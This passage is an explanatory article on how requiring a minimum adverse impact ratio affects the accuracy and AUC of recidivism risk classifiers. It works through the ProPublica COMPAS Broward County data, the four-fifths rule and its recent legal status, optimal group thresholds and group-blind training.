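# The fairness–accuracy trade-off when constraining adverse impact ratios in recidivism risk classifiers

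## Recidivism classifiers, the adverse impact ratio and AUC

A recidivism classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend and sorts people into low and high risk. Judges, probation officers and parole officers in the United States consult such tools when they set bail, pass sentence or decide how closely to supervise someone. The tools often put a larger share of Black than of white defendants in the high-risk group, and the adverse impact ratio is one measure of that gap. It is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favourable label, here "low risk", divided by the share of the other group that gets it. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, and 0.5 means the disadvantaged group gets the favourable label half as often as the other.

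A developer can train a classifier while requiring this ratio to stay at or above a chosen bound, written τ (tau). A higher τ is stricter. The requirement normally makes the predictions somewhat worse. Researchers describe this loss with a trade-off curve, which plots the best performance a given method reached on given data at each value of the ratio. Performance may mean accuracy, the share of people the model labels correctly, or AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk.

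### What the tools predict, and the Broward County data

Recidivism means a return to crime, which no dataset records directly. Developers instead train a model to predict a proxy, usually a new arrest within a fixed period, from facts such as age and criminal history.

The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that officials in Fort Lauderdale, Broward County, Florida, used the scores in setting bond amounts. Nine states gave judges the results of such assessments at sentencing.

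The article begins with two petty thefts. Vernon Prater, a white man of 41 who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and received a risk score of 3. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 with a friend. She had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases cannot show that a tool is biased, so the reporters checked thousands. Among defendants with no new arrest in two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the dispute grew into a long argument about conflicting measures of fairness.

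Researchers still use the data behind the article for practical reasons. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and Florida has strong open-records laws. They used a records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth, and published both the data and their calculations. Little like this existed before. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk tools with Jay Singh in 2013, told the reporters that she could find no substantial set of US studies on whether risk scores were racially biased.

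*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) says the investigation "helped propel" research into algorithmic fairness. Since the investigation, researchers have tested their new fairness methods on the Broward file. The file contains matching errors and records arrests rather than crimes, but it is still the obvious place to work through the definitions because it is so familiar.

### Score, threshold and base rate

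A classifier's score is its numerical estimate of risk, and the threshold is the cut-off above which a person counts as high risk. Northpointe's own bands for COMPAS are low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). ProPublica merged the upper two, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. That puts the threshold between 4 and 5. It gives these counts for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with at least two years of follow-up:

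| Outcome within two years and COMPAS label | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, high risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

A "new arrest" here means a later offence that led to a jail booking. The reporters left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court date.

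A group's base rate is the share of its members recorded in the data as reoffending. It is 51.4 per cent for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4 per cent for white defendants (966 of 2,454). This 12-point gap causes much of the difficulty in imposing a bound on the adverse impact ratio.

The full file, which also includes defendants of other races, covers 7,214 people. The COMPAS label matched the outcome for 65.4 per cent of them, while labelling everybody low risk would have been right for 54.9 per cent. The 61 per cent figure that people often quote from the investigation is the share of defendants labelled high risk who were later arrested again, rather than the overall accuracy.

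### AUC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn recidivist has a higher score than a randomly drawn non-recidivist, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the classification threshold, provided it is computed from the scores rather than the predicted labels.

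The AUC is easiest to calculate if we treat the two labels as the whole score. Of the 3,251 recidivists in the full file, 62.6 per cent have the high-risk label. Of the 3,963 non-recidivists, 67.7 per cent have the low-risk label. In a random pair of one recidivist and one non-recidivist, the probability that only the recidivist has the high-risk label is therefore 0.626 × 0.677, or about 0.42. The two share a label with probability 0.46, and ties count half, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.46/2, or about 0.65.

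A ten-point scale produces fewer ties and keeps more of the ranking. ProPublica measured concordance, which is similar to AUC but also accounts for the time until a new arrest, and found 63.6 per cent for the three bands and 66.4 per cent for the scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe's own study had reported 68 per cent, and cited a rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory and one between 0.60 and 0.70 is low to moderate.

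COMPAS ranks people only moderately well even without a fairness constraint, so a small loss in AUC can be a large share of its predictive value. Random ranking has an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC of 0.66 is an improvement of 0.16 over chance. If a bound on the adverse impact ratio lowers that AUC by 0.02, it removes about an eighth of the improvement, though only 3 per cent of the total AUC.

AUC also does not measure how often each group receives each label. In the Broward data, concordance was 62.5 per cent for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants, so the score ranks people about equally well within each group. Yet the two groups receive the low-risk label at very different rates.

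### Computing the ratio

Adding up the low-risk rows of the table gives 1,522 of 3,696 Black defendants, or 41.2 per cent, and 1,600 of 2,454 white defendants, or 65.2 per cent. The adverse impact ratio is

41.2 / 65.2 = 0.63.

Raising the adverse impact ratio to 0.80 without changing white defendants' labels would require labeling 1,928 Black defendants low risk, 406 more than COMPAS did. Raising it to 1, a condition called demographic parity, would require changing 888 Black defendants' labels to low risk.

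The adverse impact ratio depends only on the risk labels, not on whether defendants were later arrested. Each of the 532 Black defendants who were labelled low-risk and later arrested counts as much toward the ratio as each of the 990 who were labelled low-risk and not arrested. Later arrests matter only when measuring how much changing the labels reduces accuracy.

The adverse impact ratio comes from hiring, where the favourable outcome is selection. In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) used data on 2,501 job applicants. The employer had passed 60 per cent of the white, 46 per cent of the Black and 37 per cent of the Hispanic candidates, which gives ratios to the white rate of 0.77 and 0.62. The disadvantaged group's rate stays in the numerator even if it becomes the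 higher one, so the ratio can exceed 1, and Hickman and colleagues deliberately built training sets with ratios as high as 1.40. Other authors use the smaller of the two possible fractions, which never exceeds 1 but does not by itself show which group fared worse.

### How the label and the threshold change the answer

The ratio can also be calculated from high-risk labels, which 34.8 per cent of White defendants and 58.8 per cent of Black defendants received. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.59, compared with 0.63 for low-risk labels, even though the defendants and their labels are the same.

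In this case the discrepancy is harmless, since both values are far from 1. Moving the threshold makes it serious. ProPublica also tried counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, the share with a high-risk label then fell to 16 per cent for Black and 5 per cent for white defendants. The ratios for this subgroup are not the adverse impact ratio proper, which takes in everybody, but they show the mechanism:

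| Scores that count as high risk | Low-risk rate, Black | Low-risk rate, white | Ratio of low-risk rates (Black / white) | Ratio of high-risk rates (white / Black) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 10 | 55% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 8 to 10 | 84% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.31 |

The higher threshold clearly improves the low-risk ratio, enough to meet a bound of 0.80, but makes the high-risk ratio much worse. As the threshold rises, nearly everyone in both groups is labelled low-risk, so both low-risk rates approach 100 per cent and their ratio approaches 1. Both high-risk rates shrink, and the ratio of two small numbers can take almost any value.

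The same thing happens in hiring, in the other direction. Hickman and colleagues note that a procedure is more likely to fall below 0.80 as the overall selection rate drops, so they checked their models at selection rates of 50 and 10 per cent. A court whose tool labels few people low risk is like a very selective employer. A developer can therefore sometimes meet a bound by raising the threshold without changing the scores, which makes a reported ratio hard to interpret unless the overall share of low-risk labels is reported with it.

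### Ratio or difference

One can subtract the two rates instead of dividing them. In Broward County the difference is 24 percentage points whether one counts low-risk or high-risk labels.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) made a case for the ratio in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. Their example is a model that wrongly labels 2 per cent of Black and 1 per cent of white non-recidivists high risk. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but the ratio is 0.5 because the model mislabels Black non-recidivists twice as often.

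Their main theorem takes one line of algebra. Let a be the larger of the two groups' rates and b the smaller. Then

1 − b/a = (a − b)/a.

The amount by which the ratio falls short of 1 equals the difference between the two rates divided by the larger rate. Since the larger rate is at most 1, the shortfall is always at least as big as the difference. A floor on the ratio therefore also limits the difference. For example, if the ratio is at least 0.80, the two rates can be at most 20 percentage points apart. The converse does not hold, because a difference of one point is compatible with a ratio of 0.99 (rates of 100 and 99 per cent) and also with a ratio of 0 (rates of 1 and 0 per cent).

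To see how much this matters on real data, Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each of several set-ups, using the COMPAS data and a dataset for detecting lies in political statements, and computed both the difference and the ratio for every model. For false-positive and false-negative rates, models with the same difference had widely varying ratios. For accuracy, the two measures rose and fell almost together, as the formula implies whenever the larger rate hardly varies from model to model. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. Until now, most people seem to have chosen between them out of habit. Five research teams that had trained models with one of the two measures told Yeh and colleagues that they chose the difference because earlier work had.

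The recommendation is sound for rates of something rare, and false alarms in a good model are rare. It transfers less well to low-risk labels. In the same example, the model correctly labels 98 per cent of Black and 99 per cent of white non-recidivists low risk. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, so the disparity now looks negligible although no label has changed. The difference is still 0.01. An adverse impact ratio based on low-risk labels is therefore lenient when most people get the favourable label and severe when few do. The theorem holds for any pair of rates, but the experiments covered only error rates and accuracy, so they do not settle which measure works better for labels. Broward County's rates of 41 and 65 per cent are in the middle of the range, where both the ratio and the difference show a large gap. For a tool that labels nearly everyone low risk, it would be prudent to report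 both measures.

### Where 0.80 comes from, and its legal standing

The most familiar bound is 0.80, which comes from US employment practice. The four-fifths rule treats a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. A panel advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission framed the test in 1971. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission made it national by jointly adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts that adoption while arguing that the guidelines are unlawful.

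An adverse impact ratio below 0.80 never made a hiring procedure illegal by itself. Hickman and colleagues point out that an employer could still defend the procedure as relevant to the job and necessary to the business. The 0.80 threshold is a convention for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and it is not based on a theory of how much disparity is tolerable.

Courts do not apply the four-fifths rule to risk tools. The rule comes from guidelines under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment and does not cover a judge's use of a COMPAS score. A defendant could challenge a state's tool under the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law or official practice does not violate that guarantee merely because it burdens one race more than another. The defendant would have to trace the unequal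 burden to a discriminatory purpose. An adverse impact ratio of 0.63 could serve as evidence of such a purpose but could not replace it.

Title VI of the same Act came closer because it covers bodies that receive federal money, which can include state courts and prison systems, and the Justice Department's regulations under it used to prohibit disparate impact, meaning unequal effects of a practice that is neutral on its face. Only the government could enforce that prohibition, and the Department issued a rule removing it in December 2025, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes.

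That rule carried out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. The order directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. The EEOC stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and its chair asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the doctrine as the EEOC applied it was constitutional. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was not. It objected that the 1978 guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. In its view, disparities should be used only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and employers may presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.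 The Justice Department announced the opinion as a step in implementing the executive order.

Agencies have since been dismantling the framework. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which writes the federal government's hiring rules, deleted its references to the guidelines effective 31 July 2026. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines themselves had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other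 agencies' use of the guidelines.

These actions do not repeal the disparate impact doctrine. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, an executive order cannot amend a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind the courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue employers for disparate impact, as the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick noted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* after the June opinion.

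The borrowed 0.80 threshold has no legal force for a recidivism tool, so a developer who chooses it needs some other reason. The June opinion may even count against using it, because it treats race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. The opinion deals with employers and does not discuss risk assessment, but by the same reasoning, a public agency that trained its classifier to reach a target ratio between Black and white defendants would have more to justify than one that never computed the ratio.

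## Why a bound on the ratio costs accuracy and AUC

Suppose a model gives every defendant an accurate probability p of a new arrest. Expected errors are lowest when every defendant with p above one half is labeled high risk and everyone else low risk. Black defendants in Broward County have higher estimated risks on average, so this rule labels them low risk less often than it does white defendants. If a developer imposes a lower bound above the ratio this rule produces, some labels have to change, and each new label is more likely to be wrong than the one it replaces.

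How much worse depends on the person. A high-risk label on someone with risk p is right with probability p, and a low-risk label is right with probability 1 − p. Moving that person from high to low therefore loses, on average,

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

correct labels. At a risk of 0.51 the loss is 0.02 of a label, and at 0.90 it is 0.80. For a real case in between, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, report that 61 per cent of the Black defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 had a new arrest. Giving one of them the low-risk label costs about 0.22 of a correct label.

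### The most accurate classifier under a bound

Write q_B and q_W for the shares of Black and white defendants with the low-risk label. The bound q_B / q_W ≥ τ is the same condition as

q_B − τ·q_W ≥ 0,

which is easier to handle because it is linear in the two rates. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, similarly turn a bound on the ratio into a bound on a weighted sum of two error rates.

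If a developer has decided to label 50 per cent of Black and 60 per cent of white defendants low-risk, a ratio of 0.83, the most accurate rule gives those labels to the lowest-risk people in each group. If a rule instead labels one Black defendant with a risk of 0.7 low and another with a risk of 0.4 high, swapping the two labels keeps both groups' rates the same and raises the expected number of correct labels by 0.6. Swaps like this can improve any rule that is not a cut-off within each group, so the most accurate rule has one threshold for Black defendants and one for white defendants.

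Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for demographic parity, where τ is 1. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) extended the proof to bounds below 1 in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, and Menon and Williamson derived the same form for models that take group membership as an input.

It remains to choose the rates. The developer can relabel Black defendants from high to low, which raises q_B, or white defendants from low to high, which lowers q_W. With n_B Black and n_W white defendants, one change of the first kind closes 1/n_B of the shortfall, and one change of the second kind closes τ/n_W. Lipton and colleagues give the procedure. For every candidate, divide the shortfall that the change would close by the accuracy it would lose, then make the changes in descending order until the bound holds. The last change in each group then has the same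 price per unit of shortfall, which ties the two thresholds together:

½ − t_W = τ · (n_B / n_W) · (t_B − ½).

In the Broward file, n_B is 3,696 and n_W is 2,454, so at a τ of 0.80 the factor on the right is about 1.2. If the Black threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the white threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.38. The white threshold moves further because the white group is smaller, so each member has a larger effect on the group's rate.

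The number of people relabelled is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. COMPAS's labels give an adverse impact ratio of 0.63, and raising it to 0.80 requires moving either 406 Black defendants to low risk or 337 white defendants to high risk. If the developer picks them at random, each Black defendant moved loses 0.26 of a correct label on average, because 63 per cent of Black defendants labelled high risk had a new arrest. The 406 changes lose about 105 correct labels, or 1.7 per cent of the 6,150 labels. Among white defendants labelled low risk, 29 per cent had a new arrest, so each change loses 0.42 of a correct label on average, and the 337 changes lose about 143. Relabelling the Black defendants therefore affects more people but reduces accuracy less. Choosing those nearest the threshold should reduce the loss further.

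The proofs by Corbett-Davies and colleagues and by Lipton and colleagues assume that no two people have the same risk. On the ten-point COMPAS scale, however, hundreds of people share each score, so raising the threshold for Black defendants by one point relabels everyone at that score and may overshoot the bound. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that the best rule still has a threshold for each group but may have to choose at random among the people at the threshold, which a court seems unlikely to do openly. A finer score avoids most of the problem. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best rule is still a correction to the threshold when a developer constrains several characteristics at once, such as race and sex.

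### How the cost grows with the bound

A bound on the ratio can reduce performance only if the unconstrained classifier doesn't already meet it. If that classifier has a ratio of 0.75, for example, a bound of 0.70 changes nothing. Menon and Williamson define the fairness frontier as the smallest possible loss of performance at each value of the bound. The frontier is zero up to the fairness level of the unconstrained classifier. As the bound gets stricter, the frontier can only stay level or rise, because every classifier that meets a strict bound also meets all the looser ones.

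Just past that point the cost is tiny, because the first people to get a new label are those at the threshold, whose risk is almost exactly one half. The model had next to no information about which label was right for them. Later changes reach people about whom the model is more confident. To put rough numbers on it, imagine a group in which each percentage point of risk around the threshold contains 1 per cent of the members:

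| New threshold | Share of the group relabelled | Average loss per person | Correct labels lost, as a share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 0.20 | 4% |

When risk scores are evenly spread, doubling the number of changed labels quadruples the loss. Real scores are less evenly spread, but the loss can be calculated the same way from their actual distribution. Menon and Williamson's exact formula for the frontier adds up the distances between the original threshold and the risk of each person whose label changes.

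How strict the bound can be before it reduces accuracy depends on how well the features that predict a new arrest also predict race. Menon and Williamson measure this overlap, which they call alignment. If Black defendants and other defendants were equally likely to have a risk above one half, the unconstrained ratio would be 1 and no bound up to 1 would reduce accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that Black defendants in Broward County are more likely to have prior arrests, which are a strong indicator of new ones.

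Even when two groups have equal base rates, a single threshold can label a larger share of one group high risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. A threshold of 30 per cent put more of that population in the high-risk group. In an extreme case, everyone in one group has a risk of 0.51 and everyone in the other has a risk of 0.49. The base rates are nearly identical, but the most accurate single rule, a threshold of 0.5, labels the whole first group high risk and none of the second, so the ratio is 0. Raising the ratio would reduce accuracy very little, because everyone's risk is close to the threshold.

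### What parity would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues quantified the loss from imposing full demographic parity, using ProPublica's published data. They studied pretrial detention, where the favourable outcome is release. They counted only arrests for violent crimes within two years, which left 3,377 Black and white defendants. To estimate risk, they trained a logistic regression on every available feature except race, rather than using COMPAS scores, because those come on a coarse scale and Northpointe had not fitted them to Broward County. The regression's AUC on held-out defendants was 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it.

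They then fixed the detention rate at 30 per cent, the share of defendants that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk of violence, and compared detaining the riskiest 30 per cent overall with detaining the riskiest 30 per cent of each group. They repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of the data, each time training the model and setting the thresholds on 70 per cent of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

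The single threshold detained 39 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. It therefore released 61 per cent of Black defendants and 82 per cent of white defendants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.74. Under parity, 17 per cent of those detained would have been released under the single threshold, and an equal number of riskier defendants were released instead. Violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 9 per cent.

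The 17 per cent figure follows from the detention rates. Parity raises the white detention rate from 18 to 30 per cent. White defendants make up 43 per cent of the sample, so the extra detainees are about 5 per cent of all defendants. Since 30 per cent of all defendants are detained, the extra detainees make up about 17 per cent of those in detention. These extra detainees are all white, and the defendants released in their place are all Black.

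The 9 per cent increase in violent crime is the estimate for a ratio of 1, and a bound of 0.80 would produce a far smaller increase. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not estimate the effect of that bound, but their figures allow a rough guess. If 30 per cent of all defendants are still detained, a ratio of 0.80 means detaining about 37 per cent of Black and 21 per cent of white defendants, which closes a quarter of the gap between the two rates. If the increase in crime grows with the square of the distance moved towards equal rates, as in the invented group earlier, closing a quarter of the gap produces about a sixteenth of the increase, or roughly half a per cent more violent crime. The guess could be off by a fair margin because fewer real defendants have scores near the top, but it is enough to show that the 9 per cent figure does not apply to the four-fifths rule.

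For their estimate, Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that all violent crimes are equally bad and all detentions equally burdensome, although they say that relaxing this assumption would not much change the form of the best rule. They also count only immediate effects, leaving out detention's long-term effects on people and neighbourhoods.

### A perfect predictor

Even a model that makes no mistakes would lose accuracy under a strict enough bound on the ratio. Suppose a model labels everyone who had a new arrest, and no one else, as high risk. On the Broward labels, 1,795 of 3,696 Black defendants (48.6 per cent) and 1,488 of 2,454 white defendants (60.6 per cent) would be low risk. The ratio is 48.6/60.6, or 0.80.

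So the perfect predictor just clears the four-fifths rule without losing any accuracy. COMPAS, at 0.63, falls well short, so the difference in base rates cannot by itself explain its ratio. The rest of the shortfall comes from turning moderate differences in risk into yes-or-no labels. COMPAS labels 58.8 per cent of Black defendants high-risk, when 51.4 per cent had a new arrest, and 34.8 per cent of white defendants, when 39.4 per cent did. A threshold can exaggerate a gap in this way even when every individual score is accurate, as with the groups at 0.51 and 0.49.

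Above 0.80, though, even perfect foresight has a price. There is no longer anyone near the threshold, so each change turns a right label into a wrong one. The developer can flag white defendants who had no new arrest, or relabel as low risk Black defendants who did:

| Bound (τ) | White non-recidivists flagged as high risk | Or: Black recidivists relabelled as low risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
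| 0.90 | 164 (2.7% of all defendants) | 222 (3.6%) |
| 1.00 | 297 (4.8%) | 447 (7.3%) |

Each change now reduces accuracy by the same amount, so the repair with fewer changes loses less accuracy. That repair is to flag more white defendants, the reverse of the result for COMPAS's own labels. It is also the less attractive repair in its effect on defendants, because it wrongly flags 164 white defendants and helps no Black defendants. A developer who rules it out must accept 222 errors instead.

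In the middle column, moving the bound from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 164 changes, but moving it from 0.90 to 1 takes only 133. Lowering the white rate shrinks the denominator of the ratio, so each further cut has a larger effect. Menon and Williamson proved that the frontier never flattens out as the constraint tightens when fairness is measured by a weighted sum of error rates. They warn that the proof does not carry over to the ratio, and the perfect predictor is an example of why. With an ordinary score, the changes that lose the least accuracy still come first, so the curve starts out flat, but a developer who has measured the loss at 0.80 and 0.90 should not assume that the last step to 1 will lose the most accuracy.

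### AUC as four kinds of pair

AUC compares people in pairs, one recidivist and one non-recidivist. With two groups there are four kinds of pair, and the overall AUC is an average of four probabilities, one for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) sets out this decomposition and calls the two cross-group terms xAUC. In the Broward data, Black defendants are 66 per cent of the recidivists and 55 per cent of the non-recidivists, so pairs in which both are Black make up 0.66 × 0.55, or about 0.36, of the total, and nearly half of all pairs are between groups.

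To fill in the probabilities, Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict violent recidivism, and averaged its results over 50 splits. The table gives their values next to the weights, and a last column that needs some explanation:

| Recidivist | Non-recidivist | Weight | Chance the recidivist scores higher | The same after a shift of Black scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
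| Black | Black | 0.36 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Black | White | 0.30 | 0.813 | 0.718 |
| White | Black | 0.18 | 0.604 | 0.718 |
| White | White | 0.15 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| All pairs | | 1 | 0.730 | 0.722 |

The model ranks people about equally well within each group, but its accuracy between groups depends on which group the recidivist belongs to. It ranks a Black recidivist above a white non-recidivist 81 per cent of the time, but a white recidivist above a Black non-recidivist only 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. A second model, trained to optimise the ranking directly, had almost the same values (0.827 and 0.599), so the gap is not specific to logistic regression.

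Suppose a developer lowers every Black defendant's score by the same amount, so that more of them fall below the threshold. Pairs within a group keep their order. Black recidivists outrank white non-recidivists less often, which lowers the 0.813, and white recidivists outrank Black non-recidivists more often, which raises the 0.604. The last column gives the values for the shift that makes these two probabilities equal, calculated with Kallus and Zhou's formula for normally distributed scores. The gain of 0.114 applies to 18 per cent of the pairs and the loss of 0.095 to 30 per cent, so the overall AUC falls by about 0.008.

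If the original scores were accurate, no shift can raise the expected number of correctly ordered pairs. Take two people with risks p and r, where p is the larger. The pair counts toward the AUC only if exactly one of them has a new arrest. Ranking the riskier person first is right with probability p(1 − r) and wrong with probability r(1 − p), so reversing their order loses p − r correctly ordered pairs on average. This loss is close to zero when the two risks are close. A small shift reverses only pairs of people with similar risks, but a larger one also reverses pairs whose risks are far apart. The loss in AUC therefore starts flat and gets steeper, for the same reason as the loss in accuracy. In the bell-curve calculation, doubling a moderate shift roughly triples the loss.

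Kallus and Zhou also adjusted the real scores, passing the Black defendants' scores through an S-shaped curve chosen to bring the two cross-group values together. The values became 0.724 and 0.716, and the total AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. This loss of 0.013 is somewhat larger than the bell curves suggest, perhaps because the S-shaped curve stretches the scores unevenly, unlike a plain shift. Equal cross-group values are also a different target from a bound on the adverse impact ratio, so neither figure gives the AUC lost at any particular τ. Both do indicate the rough size of the loss, from a few thousandths to a little over a hundredth of AUC, compared with a whole improvement over guessing of about 0.24.

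### When a bound leaves AUC alone

If a developer keeps the score unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group, accuracy falls but AUC stays the same, because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

Separate thresholds for each group leave AUC intact, but this advantage depends partly on which scores are used to compute AUC. Suppose the thresholds are 0.60 for Black defendants and 0.38 for white defendants. Subtracting 0.22 from every Black defendant's score and applying a single threshold of 0.38 gives everyone the same label, but the AUC of the adjusted scores is lower. Computing AUC from the final labels gives a third value. For a perfect predictor whose labels are changed to flag 164 white non-recidivists, that value is 0.975 instead of 1. A reported loss of AUC, or the absence of one, therefore means little unless the reader knows which scores were used to compute it.

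Raising a single common threshold also leaves the AUC unchanged, and raising it far enough can meet any bound on the ratio. At the extreme, the tool labels everybody low risk. The ratio is then 1 and the AUC of the underlying score is unchanged, but only 53.4 per cent of the labels are correct for the 6,150 Broward defendants, against 65.1 per cent for COMPAS. Because the AUC does not reflect this loss of accuracy, anyone who judges a constrained classifier by its AUC should also check its accuracy.

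### Why group-blind training changes the ranking

Separate thresholds by race require the tool to use a defendant's race when it assigns the label, and a public agency has strong legal reasons to avoid that. The usual alternative is to use race only during training. The developer constrains the ratio on the training data, where race is recorded, and the finished model uses only the other features and applies one threshold to every defendant's score. To meet the bound without moving that threshold, the developer has to change the score itself.

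Menon and Williamson worked out what the best such score looks like. The model should label a person high risk when

risk − ½ − λ · (probability that the person is Black − k)

is above zero. The probability is the one that the person's other features imply, λ is a number that grows as the bound gets stricter, and k is a constant that also depends on the bound. In effect everyone gets a personal threshold, which is higher for people whose records resemble those of Black defendants. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived a term of the same kind for demographic parity with any number of labels and groups.

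This can reverse the ranking of two defendants. Suppose λ is 0.2 and k is 0.5. A white defendant has a risk of 0.55 and, based on his age, neighbourhood and record, a predicted probability of 0.8 of being Black. His threshold is 0.56, so he gets the low-risk label. A Black defendant has a risk of 0.52 and a predicted probability of only 0.3 of being Black. Her threshold is 0.46, so she gets the high-risk label, even though she is less risky than he is and belongs to the group the bound is meant to help.

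Shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount preserves the order within each group. The adjustment here does not, because two Black defendants with the same risk can have quite different probabilities of being Black given their recorded features. Ranking accuracy can therefore fall for all four kinds of pair in the AUC, including the two within-group kinds that a shift leaves unchanged.

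Lipton and colleagues proved that the same holds for accuracy. A group-blind classifier is never more accurate than a two-threshold classifier that matches its rate of favourable labels in each group, and it is equally accurate only if both give practically everyone the same label. This follows from the swap described earlier. With the rates fixed, no choice is more accurate than labelling each group's lowest-risk members low risk, and a model without group membership as an input will usually label a few others instead. If the remaining features reveal race completely, this disadvantage disappears, because the model can reconstruct the two thresholds from them. Lipton and colleagues doubt that such a model should have a better legal standing than one that uses race directly.

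Lipton and colleagues' clearest illustration is an invented hiring dataset of 2,000 people, in which past employers hired on work experience alone. On average, the women have about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, and the women have longer hair. An unconstrained model is 96 per cent accurate, and its ratio of women's to men's hiring rates is 0.26. Lipton and colleagues then applied a group-blind method by Zafar and colleagues, which constrains the ratio during training. The ratio rose to 1.05, but accuracy fell to 74 per cent because the model now gave higher scores to people with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men with much less.

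The effect was milder on real records. Lipton and colleagues used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university, where men and women had nearly equal admission rates, and introduced bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's outcomes to rejections. Gender was hard to predict from the other features (an AUC of 0.59). The group-blind method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose records looked more like the men's. It raised the ratio from 0.71 to at most 0.776. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 0.783 at the same accuracy, and to about 1 with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

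They repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratios below compare how often each group gets the outcome that the model predicts, whether or not that outcome is a desirable one:

| Prediction | Groups | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, group-blind | Ratio, unconstrained | Ratio, group-blind | Ratio, two thresholds at the group-blind accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
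| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | Sex | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
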